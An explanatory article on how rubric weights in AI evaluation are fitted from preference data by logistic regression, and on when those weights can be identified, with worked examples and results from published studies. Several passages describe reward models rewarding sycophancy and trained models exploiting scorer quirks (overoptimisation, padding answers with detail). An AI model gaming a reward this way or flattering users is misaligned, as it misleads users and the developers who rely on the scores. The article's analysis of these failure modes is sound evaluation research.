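# Fitted weights in AI evaluation: what they absorb from preference data and whether they can be identified

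## Atomic judgments, weights and how the weights are fitted

In AI evaluation, fitted weights are numbers that set how much each criterion counts towards a response's overall score. The evaluator estimates them from a record of which responses people, or other AI systems, preferred. Most of these responses come from large language models. Developers use the scores to compare models and to train them. Training pushes a model towards responses that score highly, so a mistake in the scoring can become a habit of the model.

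The simplest way to get a score is to judge the whole response at once, with no breakdown. This is called a holistic judgment. A person, or a second language model acting as a judge, either picks the better of two answers to the same question or marks a single answer out of ten. In *Prosa*, a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, Malaquias et al. (2026) object that a holistic judge has to combine many dimensions into one number, which hides the reasoning and makes the result harder to reproduce.

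An evaluator can also ask several narrow questions instead of asking which response is better, such as whether a response contains a factual error, is polite, or refuses the request. Each answer, either a yes or no or a mark on a short scale, is an atomic judgment, and the list of questions is called a rubric. Anyone who doubts an atomic judgment can check it against the response, which is hardly possible with "B is better". Some criteria don't need a judge. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric of 37 criteria for 69 writing tasks from online retail, and a program scores the criteria that a fixed rule can settle.

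Evaluators also split verdicts so that one answer doesn't influence another. Psychologists have known since the 1920s that a rater who likes someone overall tends to rate them higher on everything, which is called the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this research as a reason to show an AI judge one criterion at a time.

However, splitting can make judges worse at tasks where completeness matters, because a judge who looks only at fragments can miss a large omission. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports one experiment in which holistic judges with a detailed rubric did better than atomic ones on such tasks.

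### How the weights pick the winner

Once the judgments are separate, someone has to put them back together. The usual method is to multiply each judgment by an aggregation weight and add up the results. Suppose that Response A is more accurate than Response B, while B is more detailed and warmer. Write +1 for a criterion on which A is better and −1 for one on which B is better. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for detail and warmth, A wins by 0.2:

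0.6 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.2

With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, B wins by the same margin:

0.4 × (+1) + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.2

The atomic judgments are the same in both lines. If the weights sum to one, A wins this comparison when accuracy gets more than half of the total weight and loses when it gets less. An evaluator who hasn't considered whether accuracy should get 45% or 55% therefore hasn't settled whether A wins.

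*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, using a question about how to get to a campus. One answer lists two ways to travel and mentions the cost, and the other briefly recommends a single option. One set of weights puts the first answer ahead by 0.70 to 0.30, and another reverses the scores. The paper argues that a list of criteria with no rule for trading them off does not determine a winner here. A judge that picks one anyway, without declaring the extra premise, has added its own value judgment, which the paper calls "silent value completion". Explicit weights at least make the premise visible, so someone can object to it.

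Giving every criterion the same weight is still a choice of weights, and often a poor one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which equal weights score a response that gets the capital of France wrong above one that gets it right, because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing line. Overlapping criteria cause a related problem, since a rubric with three criteria for the same property gives credit for it three times.

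Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between the average score a judge gives to responses that meet a criterion and the average it gives to those that don't. Suppose a judge gives accurate responses 9 on average and inaccurate ones 3, but gives warm responses 7 and cold ones 5. The gaps are 6 and 2, so with equal weights, accuracy affects the total three times as much as warmth does. Rescaling the scores to equalize the gaps can make the rankings worse. With one small model as the judge, it reduced the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.30% to 70.26%, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria with small gaps.

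### Stated weights and fitted weights

Stated weights are ones that a person or institution chooses and writes down. For example, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on criteria introduced one after another, giving the newest criterion half of the total weight and dividing the other half equally among the earlier ones. This rule isn't derived from data, and a reader can see it and disagree with it.

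Fitted weights come from the opposite direction. The evaluator starts with preference labels, meaning records of which of two responses someone preferred, and works backwards to the weights that best reproduce them. The standard tool is logistic regression, in the form that Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, use:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

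Here d₁ is A's score on the first criterion minus B's, d₂ is the same difference on the second criterion, and so on up to dₙ. Each w is the weight on the corresponding criterion, so the sum in brackets is a weighted total like the one in the example above. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives a probability of one half, a large positive total gives nearly 1, and a large negative total gives nearly 0.

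This is called the Bradley–Terry form, after a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which each item has a strength and the chance that one beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. Here, a response's strength is its weighted score.

With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the total for A over B was 0.2, so the predicted share of raters choosing A is σ(0.2), or about 55%. If all three weights were ten times larger, the total would be 2 and the predicted share would be about 88%. A is favored either way, but the larger weights imply much more consistent raters. Fitted weights therefore need not add up to one. Their ratios show how the criteria trade off against each other, and their overall size shows how closely the raters' choices follow the criteria.

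Fitting searches for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters keep choosing the warmer response over the more accurate one, the weight on warmth rises relative to the weight on accuracy, without anyone asking the raters for their reasons. A weight can be negative if raters tended to reject responses with more of that quality. Go and colleagues first rescale the scores on every criterion to the same average and spread, because the size of a weight would otherwise depend partly on whether the judge scored out of one or out of ten. They then read each weight as the importance of that criterion *for predicting* human choices.

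In one variant, Liang and colleagues forbid negative weights and penalise every pair in which the preferred response does not outscore the other by a set margin. In another, *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses whole rankings and models each as a series of choices, in which the best response is chosen first, then the best of those that remain. Both methods produce a numerical weight for each criterion.

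The labels can come from several sources. Liang and colleagues had retail practitioners compare responses and, in their main experiments, kept only the pairs on which the annotators were unanimous. Gaebler and colleagues gave a language model the full text of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, and had it rank responses by how well they fit those principles. Go and colleagues ran an experiment in which the labels came from a reward model, a model trained on earlier preference labels to give any response a single score. Whichever response it scored higher was labeled as preferred.

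What the weights mean also depends on whose verdicts the labels record. To describe an AI judge, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits weights to the judge's own overall choices. To make the judge follow some other standard, it keeps the judge's atomic judgments but fits the weights to outside labels. The regression has the same form in both cases.

### Why evaluators fit weights, and the worry about it

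The main reason is probably that priorities are hard to state. Most people would struggle to put a number on how much warmth makes up for a missing detail, yet they can choose between two responses in a few seconds. Gaebler and colleagues make the same point about constitutions, which can say that a model should be helpful and avoid harm but can't easily specify how to balance the two. Asking a language model for the numbers doesn't solve this problem. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these models anchor on earlier answers and give inconsistent numerical ratings, so they only ask the model which of two criteria matters more and compute weights from many such comparisons.

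Fitting the weights also makes the scores agree with raters more often. Liang and colleagues compared three ways of scoring on queries held out of the fit. AI judges giving one holistic score agreed with the human preference on 78.54% of pairs. Splitting the verdict into equally weighted criteria raised this to 82.52%, and fitting the weights raised it to 88.96%, so more of the improvement came from the weights than from the split. The last figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned some settings of the fit on the same queries they report, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than six points.

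The weights are fitted to preference labels, which are holistic judgments. Evaluators split the verdict to check overall impressions, but the regression treats those impressions as the right answers. As Gaebler and colleagues put it, the labels show "which response is preferred but not why". If raters liked being flattered, the weights that best predict their choices will favour flattering responses. Labels from a reward model have the same problem, since the reward model learned from people's choices. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models can absorb labelling artifacts and unintended biases from their training data. The criteria can also be affected, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that a rubric that developers derive from preferred and rejected examples can inherit the quirks of those examples.

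A reimported value is a priority or bias that gets from the holistic labels into the final score through the fitted weights, though nobody chose it. It can return by three routes:

- The labels reward it, and the regression gives it a weight.
- The atomic scores already contain it, because the judge's overall impression coloured the answers to the narrow questions.
- A criterion stands in for an omitted factor, something that moved the raters but that the rubric doesn't measure.

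The fitted weight on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, depends on which model supplies the labels. The constitution that Gaebler and colleagues used discourages sycophancy, yet the weight was positive when Google's Gemma model ranked the responses under that constitution. It was near zero with a second model's rankings and negative with a third's.

The best evidence for contaminated scores comes from essay marking, where asking about traits separately evidently doesn't always produce independent marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the correlation between an AI judge's marks on separate traits of an essay, after adjusting statistically for the essay's real quality. The correlation averaged 0.264 across twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters on one set of essays showed almost none (0.00 to 0.07), but a second human group was about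 as bad as the average AI judge.

Length is the clearest example of the stand-in problem. Suppose that raters like longer responses, and that the rubric has criteria for accuracy, detail and warmth but none for length. Longer responses usually contain more detail, so the weight on detail rises, and it looks as if the raters care about detail. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Gaebler and colleagues corrupted a set of labels to favour job advice that matched gender stereotypes. Their rubric could record that a model treated men and women differently but not which group benefited, and the models they trained with it hardly picked up the bias. They add that the bias could still enter through other criteria that correlate with stereotyped advice.

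### Good predictions and right weights

A fit that reproduces 89% of preferences predicts well, but its weights may still not be right. In one sense, the right weights are those the developer would defend in public. By that standard, the developer should remove a weight that rewards flattery, even if the regression measured the raters' taste for flattery perfectly.

Or they may mean the weights that raters actually apply. Accurate prediction is weak evidence here too, because different weightings can reproduce the same choices. In the example above, accuracy weights of 0.6 and 0.9 fit a label recording that A beat B equally well. When Cao and colleagues told a small AI judge which six criteria to use, its agreement with outside labels rose from 63.79% to 66.83%. But the weights that best described its choices became less similar to the weights fitted to those labels, with similarity falling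 from 58.89 to 54.20 on a scale where 100 means the same proportions. They also caution that fitted weights describe how a judge behaves, not what it computes internally.

Such weights may not exist. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) studied reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose referees score papers on several criteria and also give an overall rating. The method could fit rules ranging from a strict weighted sum to much more flexible ones, and the strict weighted sum predicted unseen ratings worst. The effect of a better score on one criterion on the overall rating depended substantially on the scores for the others.

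## What preference comparisons can and cannot determine about the weights

If raters choose by a weighted sum, whether a regression can find their weights depends on the data. A weight is identified if only one value of it is compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. More labels help with only some of the problems below.

### Scale and variation

Let s stand for how erratic a rater is. The chance of choosing A over B becomes

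P(A preferred to B) = σ((w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / s)

Doubling all the weights has the same effect on this probability as halving s. With a total of 0.2, as in the earlier example, a rater with s = 1 chooses A about 55% of the time, and either change raises this to about 60%. The two changes cannot be distinguished from any set of choices, so the regression fixes s at 1, and each fitted weight is an estimate of the true weight divided by the true s.

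Preference comparisons cannot separate the overall size of a rater's weights from how consistently the rater chooses. This is mostly harmless, because the comparisons can still determine the ratios between the weights, and those ratios decide which response scores higher. It matters when someone compares raw weights between raters. If warmth has a weight of 1.2 for one rater and 0.6 for another, the first may like warmth twice as much, or may just be half as erratic. If accuracy has a weight of 3.6 for the first and 1.8 for the second, both raters trade accuracy against warmth at the same rate.

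Noise in raters' choices makes the ratios between weights measurable. Suppose raters choose the more accurate of two otherwise equal responses 73% of the time, and the more detailed one 62% of the time. Inverting the logistic function gives weights of about 1.0 and 0.5, so accuracy counts about twice as much as detail. If raters were perfectly consistent, they would choose the more accurate or more detailed response every time, and an evaluator could infer only that both weights are positive. Comparisons that set accuracy against detail would narrow the range of possible ratios, but not to a single value. With perfectly consistent choices, the fitted weights grow without limit unless the software penalises large ones. An evaluator can also keep every weighting that fits the data.

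Preference data can determine a criterion's weight only if the two responses differ on that criterion in at least some pairs. If they never do, its d is zero in every pair, and a weight of 50 predicts the same choices as a weight of 0. Software that penalises large weights will report 0, which a reader could easily mistake for indifference among the raters. For example, if no response in the data contains a threat, such software will give threats a weight of 0, no matter how much the raters would have hated one.

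A weight is also hard to estimate when the responses in a pair rarely differ on its criterion. Suppose that, among 1,000 pairs, the responses differ on one criterion in 500 pairs and on another in only 20. A weight's standard error, the typical size of its random error, shrinks with the square root of the number of informative pairs, so it is about five times as large for the second criterion (√(500/20) = 5). If a model seldom produces dangerous instructions, its developers may have the least data on the criterion they care about most.

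### Correlated criteria

Accurate responses are often detailed as well. If the differences on two criteria have a correlation of ρ across the pairs, the standard error of each weight grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 1.15. At 0.9 it is 1/√0.19, or about 2.3, so the evaluator needs about five times as many comparisons to recover the original precision. At 0.99 it is 7.1. The formula is exact for linear regression and a good approximation for logistic regression when the choices are not too lopsided.

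The regression still estimates the *sum* of the two weights well. If each weight has a standard error of 1 when the criteria are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard error of 1.41. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the sum falls to 1.03, while that of the difference between the weights is 4.5. So if the true weights on accuracy and detail are 1 and 1, the fit may well return 1.6 and 0.4, or 0.4 and 1.6, and predict new choices almost as well as the true weights would.

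The problem therefore doesn't show up in the predictions as long as accuracy and detail rise together. Training a model on the score can break that link, because padding an answer with detail is easier than making it accurate. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 1.6 on detail, training would heavily reward the padding.

Long lists of criteria make overlap hard to avoid. The 87 attributes that Cao and colleagues fit weights to include politeness and respectfulness, as well as fluency and readability. Weights on such a list can still be stable if there are enough comparisons, which an evaluator can check by refitting them on fresh data. More labels help here because correlation between the criteria adds random error to the weights but no consistent bias.

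### A factor missing from the rubric

More labels don't help recover the raters' weights when the rubric omits something that influenced their choices. Suppose raters give accuracy a weight of 1, detail 0 and a confident tone 0.8, but the rubric covers only accuracy and detail. Suppose also that tone rises by 0.5 for each unit of detail and is unrelated to accuracy. Accuracy, detail and tone are each measured as the difference between the two responses in a pair.

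In the linear case, raters report how strongly they prefer one response:

preference = 1 × accuracy + 0 × detail + 0.8 × tone + noise

Tone splits into a part that follows detail and a remainder that doesn't:

tone = 0.5 × detail + remainder

Putting the second line into the first gives

preference = 1 × accuracy + (0 + 0.8 × 0.5) × detail + (0.8 × remainder + noise)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with accuracy and detail, so it acts as noise in the least-squares fit. The regression gives a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.4 on detail, even though no rater cared about detail. A million labels would make the 0.4 estimate more precise but would not move it toward zero.

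In general, the fitted weight equals the true weight plus the omitted factor's weight times the slope of that factor on the criterion, holding the other criteria fixed. The error can be positive or negative. If confident responses tended to be less detailed, with a slope of −0.5, detail would get a weight of −0.4 and the raters would seem to dislike detail.

With either-or choices and a logistic fit, the remainder also shrinks every weight, because it makes choices look more random than they would if the regression included tone. If the remainder follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a standard approximation gives a shrinkage factor of about 0.9, so accuracy comes out at roughly 0.9 and detail at 0.36, and their ratio stays close to 0.4. Unlike in linear regression, this shrinkage happens even when the omitted factor is unrelated to everything in the rubric. This is another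 reason not to compare raw weights between groups of raters, since one group may respond more to things that nobody measured.

Held-out data may not reveal the error. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that can predict unseen preferences almost perfectly by using nuisance features that happen to correlate with what matters. Optimising such a reward produces behaviour that scores poorly on the true reward. In the example above, detail remains a useful predictor as long as detailed responses also sound confident.

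Users can create such correlations. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that people's hidden aims influence both the questions they ask and the feedback they give. For example, someone in a hurry may ask short factual questions and also prefer short answers. One could then wrongly conclude from a regression on the pooled labels that brevity makes answers to factual questions better, when these users preferred short answers because they were in a hurry.

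### Noisy scores

So far the atomic scores have been exact. In practice a judge makes mistakes, and more of them on some criteria than on others. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences between responses. In a linear regression with uncorrelated criteria and random scoring errors,

fitted weight = reliability × true weight

If two criteria both have a true weight of 1, but the judge scores the first with a reliability of 0.6 and the second exactly, the fitted weights are 0.6 and 1. The first weight is lower because the scoring errors look like differences that the raters ignored. Rescaling each score to the same spread, as Go and colleagues do, only narrows the gap to about 0.77 against 1.

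When two criteria are correlated, the cleanly scored one gains part of the weight that the noisy one loses. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 between the true qualities gives a weight of 0.53 to the noisy criterion and 1.24 to the clean one. So a criterion that is easy to judge gains weight at the expense of one that is hard to judge, even if raters care about both equally. A program can count headings without error, but checking whether an argument is sound is difficult, and that difference alone will probably make fitted weights lean towards formatting.

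The differences in reliability can be large. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared an AI judge with human graders on university chemistry answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On a single exam question, kappa was 0.93 for whether the student said that a certain electron feels a higher core charge. It was −0.39 for whether the student had *partly* explained another point, because the judge kept giving partial credit where the humans had not.

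Halo errors are worse than random ones because they can give weight to a criterion that nobody cares about. Suppose the raters' overall liking for a response is its accuracy plus other factors unrelated to politeness, and the judge adds half of that liking to every politeness score. The politeness score then helps predict the raters' choices because it contains part of the liking behind them. If true politeness and the other factors have equal variance and are independent of accuracy, the regression gives politeness a weight of 0.4 and lowers the weight on accuracy from 1 to 0.8.

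### Many raters, one set of weights

Labels usually come from many people, but a single set of weights is fitted to all of them. Suppose that half the raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and the other half give it 0. When one response is one unit more accurate, the first half choose it 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so the pooled share is 69%. A logistic fit to that share gives a weight of 0.80, which is below the raters' average of 1 and matches no individual rater's weight.

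In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) treat raters as voters, each with their own weights on a common list of features. They prove that weights fitted by logistic regression, or with any other loss function in a broad convex class, can violate two basic standards from voting theory. The first is unanimity, which requires A to score higher than B if every rater prefers A. The second applies when the majority preferences on every pair form one consistent ranking and some set of weights can produce that ranking. In that case, the fit should return it. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a wrong value in the proof, but the theorem still holds after the value is corrected.

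*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) presents a construction that needs only four responses. In an example of the same kind, two-thirds of the raters always choose the more helpful response, the rest always choose the more harmless one, and everyone judges all six pairs.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted total |
|---|---|---|---|
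| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.47 |
| D | 3 | −3.9 | 0.86 |

B is slightly better than A on both criteria, so every rater prefers B. But the logistic fit gives both criteria a weight of about −0.94, so it ranks B below A.

This happens because votes record the winner but not the margin. On helpfulness, D is ahead of A by 3 and C is ahead of A by only 0.2, but each wins two-thirds of the votes against A. The fit is therefore best when C and D have fairly similar totals, both moderately above A's. The weights that come closest to this are negative on both criteria. The one unanimous comparison, between B and A, has almost no influence because the two are so close together that ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

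The scores here are contrived, and the theorem shows only that such cases exist, a limit Ge and colleagues stress by calling their results theoretical. But violations also occur in real data. Nasipuri and colleagues tested another way of choosing linear weights on a set of human preferences, and it went against unanimous and majority preferences 16.12% less often than the logistic fit did. Ge and colleagues also offer a voting rule that meets both standards, provided that each rater's ranking follows from some set of weights. It ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes, as far as linear weights allow, and never overrides a unanimous preference. This rule settles disagreements fairly but doesn't measure anyone's weights.

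Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study a more general version of the problem. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they had. Their analysis lets the model give each response any score, rather than restricting it to weighted sums. They prove that the standard fit then ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes a response wins against the others. This ranking never reverses a unanimous preference, so the failure in the table comes from combining disagreement with a restriction to weighted sums.

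A Borda count still measures how many people prefer something and not how much it matters to them. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-advice chatbot learns not to mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, because most of its users are well off. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the mention and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2, but 80% of the votes go against it. If the minority gained only 2 units, the average user would lose 0.4, and the votes would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone in every such case. They also prove that if the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response, the fit does rank responses by average benefit, apart from some unusual kinds of noise.

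Evaluators can at least detect hidden context. In one widely used dataset, half of the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and measured how much of the variation the responses explained. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for both together. An evaluator who sees a drop like this could fit separate weights for each group of labels.

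### Values and biases

Preference comparisons cannot separate a rater's values from their biases, even with a single rater, exact scores and no missing criteria. Suppose a rater picks the more flattering of two equally good responses 70% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.85 on flattery. The rater may value flattery at 0.85, may place no value on it but have a bias of 0.85 in its favour, or may dislike it, at −0.5, and have a bias of 1.35 in its favour. All three cases produce the same labels, because the choices depend only on the sum of the value and the bias.

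Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this. They model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the observer already knows exactly how the person would act in every situation, so further observation can't help.

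Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is usually not the right one, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. The person might want nothing and just happen to act this way, want exactly whatever they do at each moment, or want the opposite and be perfectly irrational. Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a sensible one also needs a lot of information about which biases people have and how strong they are. They argue this last point informally and state it as a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. Nobody concludes that people value the digits, but the purchases alone don't rule it out.

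Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any reward function and any planner, but a logistic regression on named criteria allows very few of either. The rubric lists what raters might care about, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that they choose the higher total with some random error. Given enough variation in the data, those two assumptions identify the weights up to scale. They are examples of the "normative assumptions" that Armstrong and Mindermann say are needed to infer preferences. Such assumptions are beliefs about what people plausibly want and what counts as roughly rational, and observation can't supply them.

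But these assumptions still identify only the sum of value and bias on each criterion. Naming the criteria helps because the evaluator can then decide how to treat each one separately. Flattery is an easy case, since the evaluator can set its weight to zero. This works less well for a criterion that mixes value and bias. A weight of 0.4 on detail may reflect partly a wish for useful information and partly a habit of mistaking length for effort, and no label shows how much comes from each. The evaluator could learn more by giving raters more time or a fact-check and seeing whether the weight falls. This would still require assuming that the more considered choice is closer to what the raters value, which is reasonable but is another normative assumption.

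### When the weights can be recovered

An evaluator who chooses the responses to compare can avoid several of these problems. Market researchers do this in conjoint analysis. They show people invented products whose attributes vary independently, such as phones with every combination of price, battery life and screen size. They then work out from people's choices how much each attribute matters.

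The same design would work for AI responses. A researcher could write eight answers to one question, covering every combination of accurate or inaccurate, detailed or brief, and confident or hesitant. Half of the detailed answers are confident, and so are half of the brief ones. Every criterion varies and no two criteria are correlated, so the standard errors don't grow. Independent variation also protects against an omitted factor. In the earlier example, tone rose by 0.5 per unit of detail, which gave detail an undeserved weight of 0.8 × 0.5. In this design the slope is zero, so detail correctly gets 0.8 × 0 = 0 even if the rubric omits tone.

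*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* argues for deliberately varying the factors behind preferences instead of passively collecting preferences, but warns that controlling these factors is difficult in practice. For example, a model asked to make a brief answer more detailed may also make it sound more confident. The evaluator has to check that the versions differ only as intended, and the resulting weights may not apply to ordinary responses.

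Hollender and Kraiczy reach a similar conclusion about pooled raters. A more flexible scoring model can still reverse a unanimous preference, and they prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. Better data prevents these reversals under idealised conditions: linear weights never reverse a unanimous preference if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between responses evenly and all the differences are the same size. Both conditions matter, and the example in the table breaks both. D and A are nearly 5 units apart, while B and A are about 0.01 apart. Rescaling the differences makes them the same size, but covering all directions may take new data. Even when both conditions hold, the weights can go against a majority preference. That may be acceptable, since a compromise between two groups of raters is often better than giving the larger one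 everything.

None of this separates values from biases, and the scale remains arbitrary. But regression can recover weights accurately under the right conditions, as Rao and Callison-Burch found with the chemistry answers. The dataset has 1,240 answers to four exam questions, with the graders' yes-or-no judgments on 27 criteria and their total marks, but not how many points each criterion was worth. Rao and Callison-Burch recovered the points by regressing the total marks on the judgments. For three of the questions, the fitted weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. The weights were also close to whole numbers, between 0.95 and 1.03 for some criteria and between 1.93 and 2.04 for the others, as expected if the marking scheme gave one or two points for each item.

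This is close to a best case for identifying the weights. The graders added up points, and the regression used the same judgments they had added up, so there was no scoring noise and little room for an omitted factor. Every criterion varied, since between 15% and 93% of students met each one. The labels were total marks rather than choices between two answers, which fixes the scale of the weights.

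On the fourth question, about hybrid orbitals, R² was only 0.542. Rao and Callison-Burch traced this mainly to 13 answers that the graders had marked holistically, giving each the full 9 points under a general "correct response" flag and leaving every criterion at "false". The criteria therefore predict 0 for answers that scored 9, which adds 13 × 81 = 1,053 to the total squared error. Given the published average and spread of the scores, that alone would bring R² down to roughly one half. The paper also mentions manual adjustments of one or two points to 51 of the 298 answers, but the regression subtracts those before fitting, so they probably matter much less.

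The weights for this question are still the cleanest of the four, each equal to 1.00 or 2.00 to two decimal places. An answer that meets no criteria multiplies every weight by zero, so it has no effect on the fitted weights in a regression without a constant term. This was lucky, because if the graders had ticked one single-point criterion on each of the 13 answers, the regression would have raised that criterion's weight to explain some of the missing eight points, giving a higher R² but the wrong weight.

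## Compositional preference models: thirteen questions and a logistic regression

The chemistry graders had a marking scheme, so the regression had definite weights to find, but people who compare chatbot answers usually have no such scheme. In 2023, Go and colleagues made an early attempt to fit weights to these people's choices, using a method they called a compositional preference model. At the time, most reward models were large neural networks with no explicit criteria.

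Go and colleagues wrote 13 questions about a response, such as whether it is factually correct, detailed enough or repetitive, and had a language model answer each with a number from 1 to 10. They added the response's length, which helped on one dataset, and combined the 14 numbers by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They fitted the weights separately to 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains pairs of replies from an AI assistant, while SHP contains pairs of human replies to online posts. To answer the questions, they tried both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller open model from Google.

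A large neural network that scores responses can fit accidents of its training data, and another model trained to score well on it can then exploit them. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Compositional preference models are meant to reduce this risk by using only 14 adjustable numbers, each belonging to a property that the developers chose because it plausibly matters to people. Readers can also see from the weights what the model rewards, and the narrow scores are easier to check.

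### Overoptimisation and win rates

Go and colleagues tested the claim about overoptimisation with best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and a scorer picks the one it rates highest. The labels came from an existing reward model, so its scores could serve as the true standard. They trained a neural network and the compositional models on those labels, then checked whether the responses each model picked also improved by that standard as n grew to 256.

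A rank correlation of 1 means that the two average scores always rose together. On HH-RLHF, the correlation was 0.926 for the compositional model with Flan-T5 and 0.665 for the neural network. On SHP, it was 0.928 for the compositional model and 0.057 for the neural network. With GPT-3.5, the compositional model reached at least 0.98 on both datasets, but those tests went only up to n = 16, where overoptimisation is less likely to appear. These results are good evidence that fewer weights leave less to exploit, but they are little evidence about bias, because the tests treated any bias in the reward model as truth.

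The quality test compared each model's top choice among 16 responses with a random one from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the compositional model's choice had a win rate of 0.810 using GPT-3.5 and 0.742 using Flan-T5, compared with 0.588 for the neural network's. On SHP the rates were 0.672, 0.580 and 0.564, in the same order, so the Flan-T5 version was not clearly better than the network.

Go and colleagues used an AI, Anthropic's Claude 2, to judge these wins. They chose it because it had not scored the criteria, and they list the lack of human judges as a limitation. But they also told Claude to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, all of which have close counterparts among the 13 questions. The compositional models therefore picked responses partly by the same criteria Claude was told to use. The responses were also crude, because a small model wrote them. In one published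 example, a question asks what one can create with Java, and the two replies are a sentence defining the language and the single word "Robots". Choosing between two fluent answers from a current model is much harder.

### Agreement between two halves of the data

In another test, Go and colleagues fitted two models, A and B, to separate halves of the data, each containing 10,000 comparisons. They took the response that A scored highest out of up to 256 and compared A's score for it with B's. If that response scores highly only because of a quirk in A's half of the data, B will score it lower, and the gap will widen as the number of responses increases. The gap was much smaller for the compositional models than for the neural network. About 500 comparisons were enough for A and B to agree consistently.

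One would expect this from a model with 14 weights. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 1 and the criteria are uncorrelated, each weight has a standard error of only about 0.02 with 10,000 comparisons. So the agreement shows that sampling noise is low, but it cannot show that the weights are free of bias. For any criterion,

weight in A = true weight + bias + noise in A

weight in B = true weight + bias + noise in B

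Subtracting one line from the other removes the bias and leaves only the noise. Suppose raters throughout the dataset mistake length for effort, which adds 0.1 to the weight on detail. The weights fitted to the two halves are then both 0.1 too high, so they still match. An omitted factor or a scorer that misjudges accuracy has the same effect, because both halves share the rubric and the scorer. To find such a bias, an evaluator has to change something the halves share. The published weights allow one such comparison, between the two scorers.

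### Reading the weights

Go and colleagues printed the weights for HH-RLHF but not for SHP. Some of their labels are confusing because every scale runs from bad to good, so a 10 for "biased" means the response is not biased at all. The largest Flan-T5 weight, 0.420 on "fail-to-consider-context", therefore raises the score of responses that consider the context. The table describes each criterion by what a high score means.

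| A high score means that the response... | GPT-3.5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| is helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| gives enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| is factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| is easy to read and not too technical | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| is long | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| is specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| is unbiased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| is relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| is easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
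| considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| is not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| is not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| understands the user's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| considers the user's individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

A weight of 0.246 means that if one response is a standard deviation more helpful than the other and otherwise equal, raters choose it about 56% of the time. Weights of 0.01 or 0.02 are too small to distinguish from zero.

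Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent between the scorers, except for a few features. This overstates the agreement, since the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.27. It rises to 0.71 without helpfulness, context and readability, but those three include the largest weight in each column. Both fits used the same labels, and sampling noise is far too small to explain the change in the readability weight from 0.184 to −0.120, so the difference must come mainly from how the two models score the criteria.

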